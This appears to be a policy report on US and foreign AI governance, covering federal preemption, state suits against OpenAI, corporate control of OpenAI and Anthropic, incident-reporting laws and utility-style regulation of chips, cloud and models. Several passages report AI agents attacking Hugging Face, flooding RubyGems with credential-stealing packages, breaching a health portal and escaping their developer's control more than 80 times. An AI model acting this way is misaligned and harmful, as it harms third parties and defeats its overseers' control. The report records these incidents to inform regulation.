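- reports of safety incidents.

The ban has no expiry date. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt existing state laws. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

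State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, but only until the US attorney general sued over the same violation. A state's case would then have to stop and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it first and settle on easy terms.

The bill would also create the emergency power over AI that American law now lacks. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model for up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. During that time, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the suspension. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on new evidence. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds.

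Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote in December. By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members arrive in January, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a House that Democrats control.

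### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single national rule point out that companies release the same model in every state. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who backs the FRONTIER Act, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that it would replace "a fifty-state patchwork". The cost of a patchwork matters a great deal to a start-up that sells hiring software, but it matters less for state safety laws, because they mainly bind very large developers and resemble one another. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that many provisions in the June draft came from the state laws.

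The democratic argument for a single national rule is harder to answer. If companies build every model to comply with California law, then California's legislators in effect govern Texans, who cannot vote them out.

Defenders of state laws reply that Congress may never act. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state legislators "a backstop for tech accountability", quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. States can also try out ideas, though they have been cautious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal framework for AI safety so far, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because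 of its preemption.

A single rule is also easier to suspend. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing its own chip-export rule with an announcement, and under the FRONTIER Act the same department would write the safety rules. If it failed to write or enforce them, states could not apply their own instead. A national minimum, as in the reported redraft, would avoid this problem, but companies would not get the single standard they want.

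### State lawsuits against OpenAI

States can also use decades-old consumer laws against AI companies. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, fed people's delusions and encouraged some of them to harm themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* quotes Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, on federal legislation: "We are not going to hold our breath."

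Eight states want penalties and damages from OpenAI, and changes to ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports a more ambitious demand, that OpenAI stop developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they share human values. A state judge who granted that order would set research policy for the whole country, which supporters of a national rule object to. OpenAI says it has added protections for young users and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

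California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' July breach of Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and that its testing is a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

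Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up the profits from any misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalty would be about $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the judge counted every customer whom a misleading statement reached. The changes to OpenAI's practices matter more than the penalty, because they could include safeguards that no statute yet requires.

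California's case and the eight October cases were at an early stage in December, and no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas in November, so new officials there will decide whether to continue. The FRONTIER Act would probably not affect most of these claims, because consumer and nuisance laws apply to every business. OpenAI could still use the act to resist a state court's order for outside audits.

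### Federal demands for state records

States hold much of the information that a national government would need to keep track of its residents. In 2025 the Justice Department began asking states for their complete voter lists, including driving licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers. It said it wanted to check that states were removing ineligible voters. About a dozen states, including Texas, handed over their lists or agreed to. The department sued more than 20 that refused. In January and February 2026 federal judges, including a Trump appointee in Michigan, dismissed its cases against California, Oregon and Michigan, and the department appealed.

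The Agriculture Department asked states for the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of people who receive food aid, and threatened to cut funding to those that refused. In October 2025 a judge blocked the threat for the states that sued, because the food-aid law limits what states may disclose. States had less success with Medicaid, since the federal government already held the records. In December 2025 another judge let immigration officers use some basic details, such as addresses, but not medical information.

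Licence-plate records are harder for states to protect because private companies often store them. Illinois bars the use of its plate data for immigration enforcement. In August 2025 its secretary of state found that Flock Safety, which runs a national network of roadside cameras, had given the federal border agency access to that data. Flock then paused its trials with federal agencies.

Each of these databases has an ordinary purpose, but together they could show where a person lives, which party's primaries they vote in, whether their family gets food aid and where their car goes. Matching them used to take analysts a long time because names and addresses differ between lists. AI can do the matching and answer a plain request, such as one for a list of benefit recipients whose cars were near a protest. It will also make mistakes. Texas checked its voters against a federal citizenship database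 in 2025 and flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens, and counties soon found that some had already proved their citizenship. A system that wrongly flagged one voter in a thousand would flag about 200,000 people on a national list of 200 million.

### Germany and India

| | United States | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs most policing? | States and cities | States | States, but not in Delhi |
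| Can the centre make regional officials carry out national law? | No, but it can pay them to | Yes, this is their normal duty | Yes |
| Can the centre remove a regional government? | No | No | Yes, if Parliament approves within two months |

German states must carry out most federal laws, so they could not refuse as American sheriffs do. Their main protection is that state governments sit in the upper chamber of parliament, where they can block many of those laws before they pass. The federal government can compel a state that neglects its duties to perform them, but only with that chamber's consent, and it has never done so.

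India's central government is much stronger. It can dismiss a state's government and rule the state directly if it finds that the state cannot be governed under the constitution. It has done this more than 100 times since 1950, often to remove political opponents. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that judges could review these decisions, and direct rule became rarer. But in 2019, while Jammu and Kashmir was under direct rule, the central government took away its special autonomy and its statehood, and cut off phones and the internet there. In 2023 the court upheld the loss of autonomy. It did not decide whether removing statehood was lawful, because the government had promised to restore it. An Indian state that refused to share its data with a national AI system would risk losing self-government as well as money.

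### When the region is the abuser

Regional power also protects local abuses. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower had to send paratroopers. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. In Mississippi about 7% of Black adults were registered before the act and about 60% two years later. The Justice Department now cites the Civil Rights Act of 1960, among other laws, to demand voter lists. Congress wrote that act so that federal lawyers could inspect the records of officials who turned Black voters away.

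The political scientist Jacob Grumbach scored the 50 states on how democratic their elections and electoral districts were from 2000 to 2018, and found that Republican control of a state lowered its score. The scores depend on which rules one counts as democratic, but the finding suggests that a state can still weaken its own elections while the national system stays competitive.

Local police can misuse AI and shared data too. New Orleans passed an ordinance in 2022 that restricted facial recognition, but for about two years its police received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office looked for a woman who had had an abortion by searching about 83,000 license plate cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said he was worried about her safety, but his office's records described a death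 investigation.

Germany's federal constitution directly limits what state police can do. Hesse's police used software from the American company Palantir to search across their databases, and Hamburg had passed a law to allow similar analysis. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against both states' laws because they let police analyse people's data without a serious enough reason. It struck down Hamburg's law at once and gave Hesse until that September to replace its own with a stricter one.

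## Company governance, utility rules and structural separation

A state can sue or fine an AI company, but the company's own directors and executives decide what it builds and whom it serves. Company law determines who can overrule them from within the company. New statutes also require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. The old rules for railways and telephone networks could serve as models for protecting customers and rivals who depend on one supplier.

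### What directors owe, and to whom

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies. Judges rarely second-guess spending on safety if directors can connect it to the company's long-term value. But in 2010 a Delaware court ruled that Craigslist's founders could not weaken the rights of eBay, a minority shareholder, just because they wanted to serve the community instead of making money.

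A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose, not customers, employees or the general public. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Directors win if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no sensible person would have made it. The law therefore lets directors put safety ahead of profit but hardly ever forces them to. A company can also drop its benefit status. Elon Musk's xAI, which had been a Nevada benefit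 corporation, dropped its status in 2024 without announcing it.

A founder with enough votes can defeat any of these duties in practice. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who try to remove him.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and the board reinstated him. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not run the company without the staff. If AI takes over more of a developer's research, employees will have less leverage over boards and chief executives.

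OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they could object. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Under pressure from Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, and both attorneys general agreed not to object, on these conditions among others:

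- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' returns.
- The nonprofit's safety committee keeps its power to halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, and at least one other nonprofit director must stay off it too.

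The rule on safety decisions is stricter than ordinary benefit-corporation law, which would let directors trade some safety for profit.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) is enforceable in a San Francisco court, and neither side can end it alone. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The agreement still leaves the nonprofit free to give up its controlling shares, and an attorney general who disagreed would have to find legal grounds to stop it.

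If the company's board refused to dismiss Altman, the nonprofit's board could replace the company's directors. But the conditions let all but two of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them could be judging their own decisions. Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors choose their own successors. An attorney general could sue them for abandoning the mission but could not dismiss them for poor judgement.

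### Anthropic's trust and its share offering

Anthropic gives control of most board seats to outsiders who are meant to have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the company created a special class of shares for a trust, whose trustees could elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic chose five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

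Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of that vote through a single share, and any four of them can decide how to vote it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot form a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the class of stock sold to the public, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this arrangement with SpaceX's share offering, which left power concentrated in Musk.

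NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The four directors it appoints could do so by voting together, and if they refused, the trust could replace them. That power depends on the trustees keeping the four seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of those seats had been vacant since May, and that the chief executive could break ties on a divided board unless he had a conflict of interest.

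Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops wrote in early October, so outsiders could not check exactly how the trust might end.

A trust that nobody could overrule would itself hold unchecked power. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. A critic told Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. Trustees with full control of a leading AI developer would have far more power than that board and might be just as hard to remove.

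The share offering increases the financial pressure on whoever is in charge. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. If the directors withdrew a profitable model, the company would still owe this money.

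Listing also makes it easier to sue over the company's public purpose. Without a listing, shareholders would need a 2% stake to sue, worth about $22 billion at the offering price. Now they need only $2 million of shares. Activists could pool that much, and so could investors who think the directors give too much weight to humanity and too little to profit.

### What California, New York and the EU require

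Three laws place safety duties on frontier AI companies, whatever their corporate form. Each roughly measures a model's capability by the number of calculations used to train it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Over 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
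| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code sets at 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
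| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a safety report with each new frontier model. The RAISE Act is similar and creates an office in New York's financial regulator to receive reports. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, protect them against theft and reduce systemic risks. Most leading Western developers signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

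The American penalties are small for companies of this size. By The Tech Portal's figures, Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of 3% of its revenue for the first nine months of that year would be about $1 billion.

Incident reports are meant to help regulators learn about dangers they could not discover themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* shows how easily such a danger could go unreported. The Act defines a "serious incident" by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they harmed nobody physically, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure. "Property"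 seems to mean physical objects, so the definition, read literally, did not cover the attack.

The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but the guidelines do not bind courts. The Act may also not apply to a model that its developer never puts on the EU market, so an attack by internal models alone might not be covered. An internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, though a model that OpenAI released that month also took part.

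OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. It has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian health portal.

SB 53 has similar gaps. The theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The state's emergency office, which receives the reports, cannot demand a follow-up or a technical investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, California's governor issued an executive order directing state agencies to recommend changes. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt.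 Such a rule is easier to enforce because developers don't have to judge how dangerous an event was to decide whether to report it. The institute also wants the office to be able to compel testimony and examine the systems involved.

Regulators have made little visible use of these laws so far. California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on much older laws. The Commission plans to focus on checking whether signatories follow its code.

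### Rules for boards, auditors and owners

None of these laws determines who runs an AI company. OpenAI's board gave the safety committee its powers, and Anthropic designed its own trust. Lawmakers could instead require such bodies across the industry. US law already requires large banks to have a board risk committee and most listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors. A statute could likewise require every frontier developer to have a safety committee with the power to stop a release, and bar the chief executive from choosing its members.

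Outside audits would give such a committee information that does not come from management. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits of developers' compliance, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. An auditor that depends on its client for fees has a reason to be lenient, as the Enron scandal showed in accounting. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors, and AI auditors might need something similar.

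Congress could go further and require regulators' approval before a buyer takes control of a frontier AI company, as is already required for American banks. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2018 that employees should elect at least 40% of the directors of very large companies. Under such a rule, OpenAI's staff would have had a vote on who sat on the board, as well as the threat to leave that they made when it fired Sam Altman in 2023. This would not necessarily have made the company more cautious, since most of the staff wanted Altman back.

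### Railways and the telephone network

Company governance does little to protect a customer who has no other supplier. In the 1870s, American railways gave secret discounts to favoured shippers such as Standard Oil, helping them ruin competitors. In 1887 Congress required railways to charge reasonable rates and banned undue favouritism. This made them common carriers under federal law, meaning businesses that must serve all customers on fair and equal terms. Congress also created a commission to enforce the rules, and in 1906 let it set maximum rates. This kind of control over a supplier's prices and service is called utility regulation, and states also apply it to electricity and water companies.

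The 1906 law also barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could deny rival mines wagons. This is structural separation, a ban on owning both an essential facility and the businesses that depend on it. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it only held shares. Railways kept their interest in coal by moving the mines into separate companies.

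AT&T was subject to common-carrier rules, price regulation and eventually structural separation. It owned most local telephone networks as well as the main long-distance service. Rival long-distance companies needed AT&T's local networks to reach customers and accused it of obstructing them. The government sued, and in 1984 AT&T gave up the local networks. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% that year to about 55% a decade later.

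Critics usually object that such intervention discourages investment, because a company will build less if it cannot keep the profits. In an earlier AT&T case, in 1956, the government made the company license its existing patents without charge, including those on the transistor. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that later innovation building on these patents rose by about 17% as a result, mostly at young, small companies. There was no such increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut out rivals. One case cannot show what would happen to investment in data centres, which are far more expensive to build than an existing patent is to use. But it suggests that openness can produce more innovation by others than it discourages in the dominant company.

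Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a more serious problem. The railway commission gained authority over trucking in 1935. It then restricted new trucking companies and let existing ones agree on prices, so customers paid more. Congress loosened the rules in 1980.

### Chips, cloud computing and models

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, apply this tradition to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that one company or a few dominate much of the industry, from chips to models. Their remedies include separation, equal-treatment rules and publicly owned alternatives, as well as ordinary competition law. The table shows what each older rule might mean at each level.

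| | Common carriage | Utility regulation | Structural separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sell to all lawful buyers, without favourites in a shortage | Cap prices or profits | Chipmakers may not own cloud or model companies |
| Cloud computing | Offer published terms and a fair queue for capacity | Set prices and require spare capacity | Cloud companies may not own model developers |
| Models | Serve all lawful customers on the same terms | Cap the price of access | Developers may not compete with products built on their models |

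Nvidia's dominance gives lawmakers a reason to look at chips, and the company is also expanding into businesses that depend on them. It agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic in 2025, and in August 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia had a deal to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Price caps would work poorly because Nvidia's products change almost every year, so a regulator would always be working from old costs. A rule barring Nvidia from favouring its own affiliates would be more practical.

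Cloud computing is most like a railway because data centres are expensive to build, three companies control most of the world's capacity, and a developer cannot quickly move a large training project to another provider.

The case for utility rules is weakest for AI models, since several companies sell good ones and anyone can download others. But developers sometimes restrict access to hurt rivals. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's supply of Claude with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company. Equal-treatment rules could have given Windsurf more time.

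A duty to serve everyone could also remove a safeguard. If Anthropic had been a common carrier with no right to set conditions, it could not have refused the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons. But carriers have always been able to refuse dangerous goods, and a statute could similarly let developers set safety limits if they publish them and apply them equally to similar customers. That would prevent favouritism without forcing a company to help with every lawful use.

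### A cloud company with a stake in one developer

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. It also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Three weeks later, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Azure computing. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) put Anthropic's value at around $350 billion, so Microsoft's stake would be little more than 1%.

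Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both want the same chips, and Anthropic would pay Microsoft $1 billion for them, of which $300 million would be profit. If Microsoft refused and left the chips idle, it would lose that $300 million. Because it owns 27% of OpenAI, it would gain overall only if the refusal raised OpenAI's value by more than about $1.1 billion. In a shortage, however, Microsoft could rent the chips to OpenAI at the same price and lose nothing, so even a small benefit to OpenAI would make favouritism worthwhile. The dollar figures are invented and are not evidence that Microsoft has behaved this way. They show that the incentive to favour OpenAI is strongest when computing is scarce, which is also when losing access would hurt a rival most.

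Common carriage would require Microsoft to publish its terms and allocate capacity by a rule, such as first come, first served. An auditor would need to see the queue, because large customers negotiate private contracts and Microsoft could blame any delay on a technical problem. Common carriage should also bar Microsoft's cloud staff from passing on what they learn about a rival's plans. For example, a surge in orders might reveal that Anthropic is about to train a new model.

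Utility regulation would also control prices, which would prevent overcharging. But if the regulator set prices too low, Microsoft would build fewer data centres and the shortage would get worse.

Structural separation would make Microsoft choose between its cloud business and its share of OpenAI. This would remove the motive for favouritism, so nobody would have to detect it. But a ban on outright ownership would not cover Microsoft's 27% stake, just as the 1906 railway law did not cover railways' shares in coal companies. The ban would also have to cover minority stakes, shares of revenue and rights to research.

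The main drawback is that developers would find it harder to raise money. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, The Tech Portal reports, and their early investments helped it compete with OpenAI. Now that Anthropic can raise $81 billion from the public, the need for funding is a weaker reason to let cloud companies keep large stakes in established developers, but a start-up may still have few other backers. A compromise would be to allow small stakes without board seats or access to research, and require the cloud company to sell them once the developer is large enough to raise money elsewhere.

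### Competition cases in the United States and Europe

American authorities have studied these arrangements more than they have changed them. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission reported that Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's investments in AI developers gave the three companies rights to consult on decisions and see confidential information. The deals also required the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. In its case against Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its stake in Anthropic, then dropped the proposal in March 2025 because a forced sale might have unintended effects on the AI industry. That September a judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini assistant, but did not break up the company.

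The EU relies more on rules that apply before anyone proves an abuse. From January 2027, its Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch supplier. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how dominant platforms treat businesses that depend on them. A month later it opened a competition case against Meta for shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp's tools for businesses. Italy's competition authority soon ordered Meta to suspend the policy while it investigated. The WhatsApp dispute is close to a common-carriage case, because rivals want to reach customers over a network that Meta owns.

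### When the regulator becomes a point of control

An official who decides which developers get computing power could reward allies and punish critics. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American president can dismiss the members of the Federal Trade Commission, so making the regulator formally independent would offer little protection. A company that depended on a price ruling or a licence might drop a lawsuit or change its models' outputs without any public order.

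The three approaches differ in how much power they give officials. Utility regulation gives them the most, because the regulator keeps deciding on prices and capacity. Separation needs one large decision and then less supervision, though AT&T's break-up still required a federal judge, Harold Greene, whom a president could not dismiss, to rule for years on what the new companies could do. Equal-treatment rules need not depend on a regulator if customers can enforce them. Under the 1887 railway law, a shipper harmed by favouritism could sue the railway directly.

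## How legal limits fail, and whether they can bind those who control AI

If a shipper won a case against a railway, the government would enforce the judgment. It is less obvious why a government would obey a judgment against itself. In *Parchment and Politics*, the law professor Levinson (2011) quotes another scholar asking why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". In the United States, the marshals who carry out federal judges' orders work for the Justice Department, and soldiers answer to the president. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that no law could bind a sovereign, because the sovereign could repeal any law that got in the way. Yet presidents usually leave office when they lose elections, and President Trump withdrew his federalised troops from Chicago after the Supreme Court ruled against him.

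Legal limits often fail. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of only 16 years.

### Madison's "parchment barriers"

In February 1788, James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, argued in *The Federalist 48* that most American states had relied too heavily on "parchment barriers", meaning written constitutions that assigned separate powers to each branch. He thought the legislature was the branch most likely to exceed its powers, because it controlled the money and its powers were hard to define. In Virginia, judges and executive officials depended on the legislature for their pay, so they could hardly resist when it decided matters that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, an official council found in the 1780s that the legislature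 had violated the right to trial by jury and changed judges' salaries, which the state constitution required to be fixed.

Madison's remedy was to give each branch some control over the others, so that officials who defended their own power would also be defending the constitution. Levinson objects that this remedy also depends on people following rules. If a majority can ignore a rule against imprisoning people without trial, it could presumably also ignore a rule about how to appoint judges. Madison never explained why the second kind of rule would be harder to ignore.

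### Who keeps a government within its limits?

Weingast argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) that a limit on government lasts only if officials are better off respecting it. They are better off respecting it if they expect citizens to resist a breach together, but citizens find it hard to coordinate such resistance.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a ruler can survive resistance from either of two groups but not from both, and a group loses 1 by resisting. If the ruler takes 3 from each group, both would gain by resisting together, since each would lose 1 and get back 3. But a group that resisted alone would lose another 1 and recover nothing, so each may wait for the other. A cleverer ruler takes 3 from one group and gives 1 of it to the other. The favoured group then has no reason to help the other resist unless it fears it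 will be next.

A constitution can help by setting out in advance, for both groups, what counts as a breach. Its rules must be clear, public and stable to do this, as Hadfield and Weingast argue about law in general in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*. Fearon (2011) applies similar reasoning to elections in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*. People disagree about how well a government is performing, but everyone can see when it cancels a scheduled vote, so with a fixed election calendar they know when to rebel. Weingast and Sonia Mittal add that constitutions are more stable if they restrict what the winners can do, according to Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions*. The losers then have less to fear and less reason to fight.

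*Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity* (González de Lara, Greif and Jha, 2008) argues that the important resistance to a ruler comes from administrators, its term for anyone who carries out the ruler's decisions, from soldiers to self-governing towns. Administrators can defy a ruler more safely than other citizens because their defiance weakens the state that would punish them. In medieval Venice, few formal rules limited the doge, the elected head of state. Several doges tried to become dictators and failed, usually because the city's great clans, rather than the public at large, resisted. During Spain's attempted coup in 1981, conscripts refused to support their rebellious officer.

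Administrators also look after themselves. Venice's leading families eventually made membership of the ruling council hereditary and shut everyone else out.

Dragu and Polborn's 2013 article *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* uses a mathematical model to show that officials' choices depend on one another. When a ruler orders something illegal, each official weighs the rewards of effort against the risk of punishment if the ruler later falls. If most officials repress protests energetically, the ruler will probably survive and the risk is small, so each official does better by joining in. If most make little effort, the ruler may fall, and the keenest officials will face the heaviest penalties. The same officials, under the same law, could therefore settle on either course. A well-known law can lead them to hold back by helping each official predict what the others are likely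 to do.

Levinson asks why powerful groups support institutions that sometimes rule against them. Parties that expect to take turns in government have reason to leave the courts independent, since each will need protection when it is out of office. Campaign groups that have learned to win lawsuits will defend the courts' authority. Some institutions also create their own supporters. For example, people who gain the vote will not vote to give it up.

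These reasons can disappear. A party that never expects to lose again has little use for independent judges. Levinson notes that after Thomas Jefferson's party won power in 1800, it began impeaching judges, intimidated the Supreme Court, and repealed a law that its defeated rivals had passed to entrench themselves in the courts. Chafetz replies that interests do not fully explain why people obey a constitution, because some do so out of a sense of moral obligation.

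### How four governments removed their limits

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by elected leaders, usually through formally legal steps. In Hungary it began in 2010, when Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won about 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, which let it change the constitution without other parties' votes. Fidesz gave itself control over nominations to the Constitutional Court and barred the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws. In 2011 it passed a new constitution without opposition support and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. It also cut judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the lower retirement age in 2012, but by then other judges had taken many of the posts.

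Fidesz also filled a new media regulator with its own nominees, for nine-year terms. In 2018, friendly owners gave more than 400 news outlets to a single pro-government foundation. New election rules helped the largest party, so in 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with only 45% of the vote.

Poland's Law and Justice party won a majority in 2015 but not enough seats to amend the constitution, so it broke constitutional rules it couldn't change. Its ally, President Andrzej Duda, refused to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and swore in others instead. The government refused to publish some of the tribunal's judgments, and by the end of 2016 the party's appointees controlled it. The party also took control of public broadcasting. From 2017 it let parliament choose most members of the council that nominates judges.

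In Turkey, part of the army attempted a coup in July 2016, and about 250 people died. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. The authorities dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, including about 4,000 judges and prosecutors, and closed more than 100 media outlets. The dismissals went beyond the plotters and included academics who had signed a peace petition months before the coup attempt. In April 2017, while the emergency was still in force, 51% of voters approved constitutional changes that abolished the post of prime minister and gave the president more control over judicial appointments.

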